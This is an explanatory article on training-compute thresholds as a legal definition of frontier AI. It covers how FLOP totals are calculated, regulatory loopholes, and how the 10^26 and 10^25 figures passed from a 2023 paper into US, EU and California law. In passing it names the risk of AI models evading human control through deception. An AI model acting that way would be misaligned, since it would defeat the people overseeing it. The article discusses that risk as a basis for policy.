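# Training-compute thresholds as a definition of frontier AI: where 10^25 and 10^26 came from and how they spread

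## What a training-compute threshold is and what it is meant to define

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that picks out AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. A developer that uses more than a stated number of operations to train a model, usually 10^25 or 10^26 (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros), takes on duties that developers of models below the threshold do not have. The United States adopted such a rule in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. The European Union, California and New York have enacted similar rules.

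Lawmakers turned to these numbers because a company about to train a model has to know whether it must test the model for dangerous abilities and report the results. A rule meant for the most powerful models can identify them by a description or by a number, and President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) uses both. It describes a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The number is 10^26 operations, which was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical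 conditions.

The EU AI Act also uses both. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A definition based on dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, addresses the worry directly, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it begins, although that number does not show whether the model will have those abilities.

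### Training, and the unit that measures it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large number of parameters in a certain arrangement, and training as the process of adapting those parameters to data. For a language model, the data are mostly text. The training program has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Each prediction and correction consists of simple arithmetic, mostly "multiplying big tables of numbers together", as the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told a reporter in 2024.

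One addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as a fixed count of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The executive order's threshold also counts operations on whole numbers. This makes little difference today because most training uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change.

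Training compute is the total number of operations performed over the whole training process. Hardware speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and multiplying a chip's speed by the running time and the number of chips gives the total. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real chips run below their top speed, and which operations to include in the total is a separate question. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, though they acknowledge that their assumption about the cost of renting chips is optimistic.

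The executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, and owners of computing clusters to report any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations *per second*. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

The threshold counts total operations, but it is easily mistaken for a speed. In September 2024 the Associated Press article *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) said that developers had to report any model trained on 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. No computer comes close to that speed. Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, reached 1.35 × 10^18 calculations per second in a test that Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer hits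 new highs in third year of exascale* (2024) reported two months later. At that rate, it would take about 74 million Frontiers to perform 10^26 operations per second. The test used more exacting arithmetic than AI training needs, but that difference is far too small to close the gap. A single Frontier could perform 10^26 operations in total in about two years and four months.

The fuller copy at ABC News makes the same mistake about the European threshold. Other copies, including those from Tulane University and the television station KTVZ, open with the same sentences without the words "per second", so the agency probably corrected the story at some point. All the copies give the figure 10^26 correctly, but adding "per second" turns a total number of operations into a speed, and a reader couldn't detect that error from the figure alone. The abbreviation "flops" adds to the confusion because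 people use it for both quantities. The mistake is harmless enough in a news story, but in a statute it would have produced a rule that applied to no model.

### Why compute was expected to indicate ability

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's *loss* falls predictably as training compute grows. Loss measures the model's error on its training task. For a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the text that actually came next. The relation is roughly a power law, L = aC^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

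This gave regulators two things they wanted. They could expect a model trained with much more compute to be better at its task, other things being equal, before anyone tested it. And a developer could not easily evade the threshold, because with a given design and training method, less compute means a weaker model. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a benchmark score, which a developer might be able to lower while leaving the model about as capable.

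Loss, however, is an average over a large amount of mostly harmless text, so a slightly lower loss does not show whether a model has learned to find flaws in software or only to write better recipes. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, acknowledge that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though for some of these, performance improved again with still larger models. On other tasks, ability appeared to jump while loss fell gradually. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well public institutions cope when something goes wrong.

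They conclude that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, so compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". These imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8, and the errors at each step were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 0.8 is illustrative, and the true values may be higher or lower. Hooker (2024), a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, sees no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk, and concludes that thresholds "as currently implemented" are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk.

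### From compute to legal duty

The reasoning behind a threshold is that a lot of compute suggests a capable model, a capable model could do serious harm, and its developer should therefore have obligations to the public. Most of this reasoning appears in *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The recital says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It concludes that the law should set an "initial threshold" of operations, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk. According to JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), the harms regulators have in mind include AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

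These steps rest on very different kinds of evidence. Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss many times. The claim that a capable model might do catastrophic harm is a judgement about people and institutions as much as about software. What a developer should then have to do is a political decision that scaling laws cannot inform.

Legislators have mostly kept the duties modest, which suits such a rough measure. Under the US order, companies above the line had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. California's current law, SB 53, requires safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The EU goes further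 by also requiring developers above its line to reduce the systemic risks they find and secure the model against attack. Even there, the operation count only determines which developers must assess their models for these risks, and what they have to fix depends on what they find.

Under the executive order, the developer of a model above the 10^26 threshold would have had to report it but could have continued training. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz's objection, which was to ask what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size, was therefore somewhat misplaced. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bills, defended the figure as a clear way to exclude models that evidence had shown to be incapable of critical harm. Most models fall far below the threshold, so their developers can ignore the rule.

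In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat compute as a first filter because operation counts are easy to calculate and available early. Tests of a model's capabilities are slower but measure danger more directly, so they should decide whether the developer needs extra safeguards. In their view, direct estimates of risk would be the best guide in principle but are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. By this reasoning, compute can be a poor measure of danger and still be a useful filter, unless it lets the dangerous models through or stops so many harmless ones that the closer examination serves little purpose.

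### Three tests of a definition

Any such rule depends on a *problem definition*, a statement of what is wrong, what causes it and who must act. Executive Order 14110 had a fairly complete one. It identified highly capable models as a possible source of easier weapons-making, automated cyberattacks and AI systems beyond human control, and it required the companies developing them to report to the government. The figure 10^26 specified only which models were covered. Anyone who adopts the figure alone still has to define the harms and decide who must act.

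One way to judge a definition is by whether other drafters copy it. The definition of "floating-point operation" in Article 3 of the AI Act matches the one in Executive Order 14110 word for word. The Act was published in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), about eight months after the order. The EU's compute threshold, however, is ten times lower than the order's.

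President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which introduced the 10^26 threshold, on 20 January 2025. Eight months later Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold in California law. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 defines a frontier model by more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase taken from the rescinded order. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for classified tests of cyber ability to identify "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Federal Register text leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency instead of setting it at 10^26.

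The last test is fit, meaning whether the definition still picks out the models it was written to cover. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists seven models, one per company, as the frontier in May 2026. Yet at least 30 models had already crossed the EU's 10^25 threshold by June 2025, according to figures Sexton cites from the research group Epoch AI, while only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. Listing one model per company is a strict standard, but the EU's category had plainly grown wider than its phrase "the most advanced" models suggests. The three tests can disagree, because legislators can keep copying a figure long after it has stopped picking out the right models.

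| Text | Date | Training-compute figure | Source for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed 30 October 2023; rescinded 20 January 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Federal Register |
| EU AI Act | Published 12 July 2024; rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations, and a cost of at least $100 million | ABC News |
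| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Orrick |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Sexton |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | None; classified tests of cyber ability | Congressional Research Service |

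## How training compute is counted

Developers have to calculate training compute, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each method and let developers choose between them.

### From the model and its data

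For a language model of the usual design, the first formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model processes in training.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out the correction afterwards takes four more, because it requires two calculations, each with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The first finds how much a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The second carries the error back to the previous layer, so that the program can correct that layer too. The program changes the parameters only once per large batch of tokens, so that step adds almost nothing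 to the total.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

A token counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Counting each token only once would make both totals 164 times lower.

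The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used per token. The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the passage, which is a small share of the total unless the passages are very long.

### From the chips

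The second formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of it partly because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Those 70 million chip-hours would cost about $140 million at $2 each, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth of that.

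In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the same price and utilisation but estimated that 10^26 operations would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark assumed that the developer would store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles the H100's peak speed. Clark then multiplied the costs by 1.5 to allow for bugs and breakdowns, which gave $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. On the older A100 chip, at 60% utilisation and 80 cents per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost $119 million before that allowance.

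An outsider estimating a run's compute can easily use the wrong chip speed. Clark points out that Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, a figure that relies on a shortcut training generally can't use. The usable peak is half that in 8-bit arithmetic and a quarter in 16-bit. Someone who knew the chips and dates of a 16-bit run exactly, but used the datasheet figure, would overstate the total fourfold.

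Utilisation is often a guess as well. For one of its examples, the Commission had only a published figure of 370,000 H100 hours, assumed 50% utilisation, and got 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 40%, the result would have been a fifth lower.

### Which operations belong to the total

Two people can apply the formulas correctly and still get different totals, because they first have to decide which operations count as training. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and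 the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

| Activity | European Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count all operations that update the model | Count |
| Synthetic data (training material that a model generates) | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | No specific rule |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Leave out | No specific rule |
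| Merging models, or starting from an existing model's parameters | Count the training of the earlier models | Count the original run of a model that the developer modifies |
| Distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output) | Leave out the teacher's training | No specific rule |
| Separate models that score the main model's attempts | Leave out their training | No specific rule |
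| Tests and red-teaming | Leave out | No specific rule |
| Number formats of lower precision | Count every operation equally | No distinction; whole-number operations also count |

The Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the developer needed that work to build the model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because finding the best 10 required generating the rest. A data-generation experiment that fails altogether does not count, since it only taught the researchers something. In practice, it will often be up to the developer to say whether unused text was part of a selection process or a failed experiment. Publicly available synthetic data are exempt because it may be impossible to tell them from other public text, but as worded, the exemption seems to let a company reduce its total by publishing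 the data it generated.

A hardware fault can force a developer to return to a saved copy of the model and repeat part of the training. The Commission has no specific rule for the lost steps, though its general rule appears to exclude them because they added nothing to the finished model. Multiplying chips by running time includes these steps, while 6 × P × D does not. The two methods also give different totals when a program saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If the program repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission lets developers leave out the extra two.

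Reinforcement learning fits the first formula worst. A model may write many long attempts at a problem for each correction, using about two operations per parameter for every token. The developer may then discard most of those attempts. SB 53's wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning, seems broad enough to include them. The Commission's general rule also seems to include them, but its list of examples does not cover the attempts themselves.

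Numerical precision doesn't affect the count, so the law treats Clark's 8-bit run as the same size as a 16-bit run that costs twice as much. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic could argue that the threshold doesn't apply. California's SB 53 rules out that argument by counting integer operations too.

It is also unclear when the counting stops. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to methods for improving a model "prior to deployment". The Commission, however, treats everything the same company later does to a model as part of that model's life, and tells developers to keep tracking the total throughout. On that reading, a model could cross 10^25 after release.

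### When another company continues the training

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the company that finishes a model may have done very little of the computation. A law that sets a compute threshold therefore has to specify whether the earlier computation counts toward that company's total.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its legal "provider", with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

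If a company modifying a model can neither find out nor estimate the compute used to train the original, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A company that knew nothing about Llama's training would face a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter of the limit for a company that had the figures. If a company exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the new version also carries systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be that large.

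SB 53 has no such fraction. If a travel company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for customer service with another 10^22, SB 53 counts the total. The result is a frontier model, although the company contributed less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a version above the threshold, it might technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue exceeds the $500 million at which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

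A "frontier developer" is a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. Read naturally, this means the person's own computing, so the travel company is not covered. But the specification includes the original training run, so a court could add the base model's operations to the company's own. The first reading better fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

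Curl also describes a drawback of counting only a company's own operations. Firms such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could build products near the frontier on open-weight models and stay outside the law. Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, which would cover Google and Microsoft and exclude Airbnb. However, this would create a new dispute about what counts as a substantial AI business.

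Both readings require knowing how much compute went into the base model, and Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose this figure for Qwen. An open-weight model's parameter count is public, so the missing figure is usually the number of training tokens.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold may try to make its model more capable without adding to the official compute count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways of doing this under the AI Act, the 2023 executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047.

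The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stop a training run just below it and call the rest fine-tuning. The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which probably includes fine-tuning, but Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting all of it would be impractical. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or over several. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.4 × 10^25 would then cross the American threshold.

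Pistillo and Villalobos derive the 15% from the scaling law for loss, with the exponent b at about 0.15. Loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they require a 2% improvement before they treat a gain as real. Reducing loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, which they round up to a 15% increase. However, average loss may not reflect gains in particular skills. They cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so a 15% rule would catch disguised retraining but miss improvements of this kind.

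Another way to stay below a threshold is to grow a model, using the parameters of a small trained model as the starting point for a larger one. In experiments, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute. If each stage is below the threshold but the sum is above it, the model still crosses the EU threshold, which applies to "cumulative" compute. The Commission's later guidelines confirm that developers must count the compute used to train the parameters they start from. If even the sum is below the threshold, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24.

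A company could also use distillation to avoid a threshold, by training a teacher model above it, never releasing that model, and selling a student model that took a tenth of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. A few months later, the Commission instead excluded the teacher's training compute from the student's total. SB 53 addresses part of the problem because a person becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it goes on sale. The company would still need to report on the risks of using the teacher internally if its revenue was high enough, though the student could fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Curl suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute as well.

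The last loophole is to shift compute from training to use. A model can produce better answers by using more operations on each request, for instance by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would therefore add that equivalent training compute to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used a thousand times the normal compute per request would count as a 10^26 model.

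With this repair, developers lose the advantage of knowing the total in advance, because the compute used per request may vary between users and change after release. The exchange rate between training compute and compute per request also depends on the task. In mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per request could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Their proposals on fine-tuning and multi-stage growth still count operations actually performed, while lower thresholds for student models and credits for compute at the time of use convert those operations into an estimate of what the model can do. They acknowledge that the conversion rates come from other researchers' experiments, which were not designed to measure such savings.

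### Who can check the total

Most leading developers publish neither a model's total training compute nor the figures needed to calculate it. The research group Epoch AI estimates totals from public information and grades each estimate in its database by confidence. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 30 of a "speculative" one, each with 90% probability. Even a confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations therefore has a 90% range of about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which extends to both sides of the EU's threshold. Uncertainty also affects the count of models above 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough dividing line for general-purpose models. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose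 AI model or not*.

Developers have much better information, but the Commission still accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore use between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. The developer does not have to notify the Commission at that stage, but it has to monitor the total as training proceeds.

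A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, so officials can at least examine the assumptions. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model and impose a fine.

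Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

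California gives outsiders less information. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The legislature recognised the difficulty. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria that the department must consider before it recommends any change to the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. One criterion is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Training compute does badly on this because the total is known mainly to the developer. It does best on another criterion, which is whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply.

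## Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

One of California's criteria is whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same requirement for any legal definition of frontier AI and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold that would meet it. President Biden's executive order used that figure in October. A draft of the EU's AI Act dated 28 November also used it, but by 7 December the negotiators were working from a text that used 10^25 instead.

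### The paper of July 2023

Twenty-four people wrote the paper. They came from AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab), universities, a law firm and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to a note under their names, not every author endorses every claim, and their employers may not either. One of the writers, Hooker, called compute thresholds shortsighted a year later.

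Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They acknowledge that this definition is too imprecise for a law, and they discuss how to tighten it in Appendix A. They argue that a legal definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think dangerous, and that a developer should be able to apply it before building the model. Meeting both requirements was hard because nobody had a rigorous way to predict a planned model's abilities. That left lawmakers with what a developer knows in advance, mainly the data, the algorithms and the compute.

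The appendix mentions 10^26 in two proposals. One is to treat every foundation model trained with more than that much compute as potentially dangerous, which makes the figure a trigger for regulation. The other is a blanket exemption for models trained with less, so that universities and small companies can be certain the rules don't apply to them. With an exemption, a regulator could still use other criteria to decide which models above the threshold are dangerous. But an exemption requires more confidence about the models below the threshold, since the appendix reserves exemptions for models with "no reasonable probability" of dangerous capabilities. In both places the figure is only an illustration, introduced once with "for example" and once with "say".

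A footnote to the exemption estimates that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. Few organisations could spend that much on one model, so the exemption would protect small developers. The paper also points out that a company able to pay for so much compute can probably afford to comply with the rules. These costs don't show that danger begins at 10^26. The appendix on scaling laws gives evidence that more compute brings broader and deeper abilities, but it doesn't single out any amount.

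The paper also includes two proposals that don't use a fixed compute threshold. Regulators could take the most capable models already shown to be safe and regulate only new models they expect to be more capable. They would have to judge whether a planned model would be better, and even one trained with less compute might be, if it had a better algorithm or data. Some of its authors preferred to regulate any development that aims at new and broad capabilities, which a law might define as using more compute than any system already in use.

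Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation and found none of the approaches "fully satisfying". They expected a fixed threshold to become less effective as algorithms improved, and suggested that it might be lowered over time according to a formula.

### The American order

Executive Order 14110 resembles the paper by Anderljung and colleagues in its wording as well as its figure of 10^26. The paper lists four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive and personalised disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes all of these except disinformation. The paper describes evasion of human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes the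 order's wording as "through means of deception or obfuscation". These similarities make it likely that the order's drafters used the paper or a text based on it, though only the drafters could confirm this.

The definition also requires that the model be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material such as text without human labels. Under the order, a model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

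The order's minimum size, tens of billions of parameters, excluded far fewer models than the compute threshold did. Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, easily met the size requirement with 180 billion parameters. But training it took only 2.78 × 10^24 operations, about 1/36 of the reporting threshold, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced in Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*.

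The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before replacing the interim figure of 10^26, and to update the technical conditions regularly after that. It also used 10^26 provisionally in a separate rule that would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order before the department had completed the rule or replaced the interim figure.

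The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Specialised scientific models need much less compute than general language models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took minimal compute to train by comparison. It also describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours, MegaSyn found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons.

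Unlike the paper, the order covered some narrow models. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left these out of their definition and thought that more targeted rules would suit them better. The order's own definition in words fits them poorly. Training a protein model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, enough to cross the biological threshold, but the model would have had far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters in the definition. The interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold, while the reporting duty as a whole concerned dual-use foundation models, so the developer could have argued that it had to report or that it did not.

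The order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, applied to machines in a single data centre linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. It fits well with the threshold for models, since a cluster just large enough to report, with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take about a month to train a model just large enough to report. The drafters may have worked out one threshold from the other, but the order doesn't explain either.

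When President Biden signed the order, the model with the most training compute was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the amount, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the order's 10^26 threshold. Even if the true value were three times larger, the margin Epoch allows for its most reliable estimates, GPT-4 would still have been below the threshold.

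*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* groups the executive order with proposals to regulate only models larger than those already in use, some of which would have set the threshold at 10^27. The essay *On the Executive Order*, whose author was worried about the most powerful models, judged the thresholds to have been set "reasonably and conservatively". The order itself gives no reason for choosing 10^26 over another figure above GPT-4's training compute.

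### The European negotiations

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated AI systems by their use. It banned some uses, classed others as "high-risk", and set no special rules for most. This approach did not suit a model that other companies could build into almost anything. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces how the member states' governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, first excluded general-purpose AI and then extended some of the high-risk requirements to it. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

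The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could take ChatGPT into account. It approved its text in committee in May 2023 and in plenary on 14 June. The text added Article 28b, which would require developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, test the model throughout development, document it and register it in an EU database. These duties applied to every foundation model, regardless of size.

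Parliament's text did not set a compute threshold, but Bas points to two provisions that came close. One required developers to state the computing power and training time in their technical documentation. Under the other, a new AI Office would track large training runs and publish guidelines on the thresholds for calling a run "large". Crossing such a threshold brought the developer no additional duties.

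According to Bas, some critics of Article 28b said its requirements were too vague and too weak for the most capable models, while others said some of them were a heavy burden for small developers. Separate tiers could address both complaints. In mid-October 2023 Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a category of "very capable foundation models". The idea won broad support at the next round of talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, but the negotiators still had to decide which models counted as very capable.

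In a paper for the negotiators dated October, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute, training data or numbers of users unsuitable. It wanted binding rules only for general-purpose AI in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for the developers of the most advanced models. The negotiators were therefore already discussing compute thresholds that month, probably before President Biden signed the American order on the 30th.

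Soon after the order, Bas's note for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group on global catastrophic risks, recommended compute as the first criterion but suggested a much lower starting point of 10^24. About ten models from seven organisations then exceeded that, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A threshold of 10^23 would have added about twenty more, including BLOOM, an open-source model whose developers probably could not have afforded to meet the duties under discussion. Bas also wanted a safety margin below the most advanced models, because users can make a model more capable after release by giving it tools, better prompts or further training.

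Bas advised against putting any of these figures into the Act. By one estimate, better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of language ability every 5 to 13 months, which was a reason to lower the threshold over time. A growing understanding of existing models was a reason to raise it. Bas instead proposed defining a very capable foundation model in words, as one with a wide range of high capabilities produced by resource-intensive training. The Commission would set the benchmarks and thresholds separately, so it could change them without amending the law.

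The talks nearly failed over whether to have binding rules for these models at all. On 10 November Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models (Bareis, 2023). At the end of the month they still did not support Spain's approach and favoured codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

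The draft that Spain sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already contained most of what became Article 51. Under it, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations was presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The draft used the same number as the American order issued 29 days earlier and defined a floating-point operation in the same words, which is strong evidence that the Council's drafters had worked from the American text.

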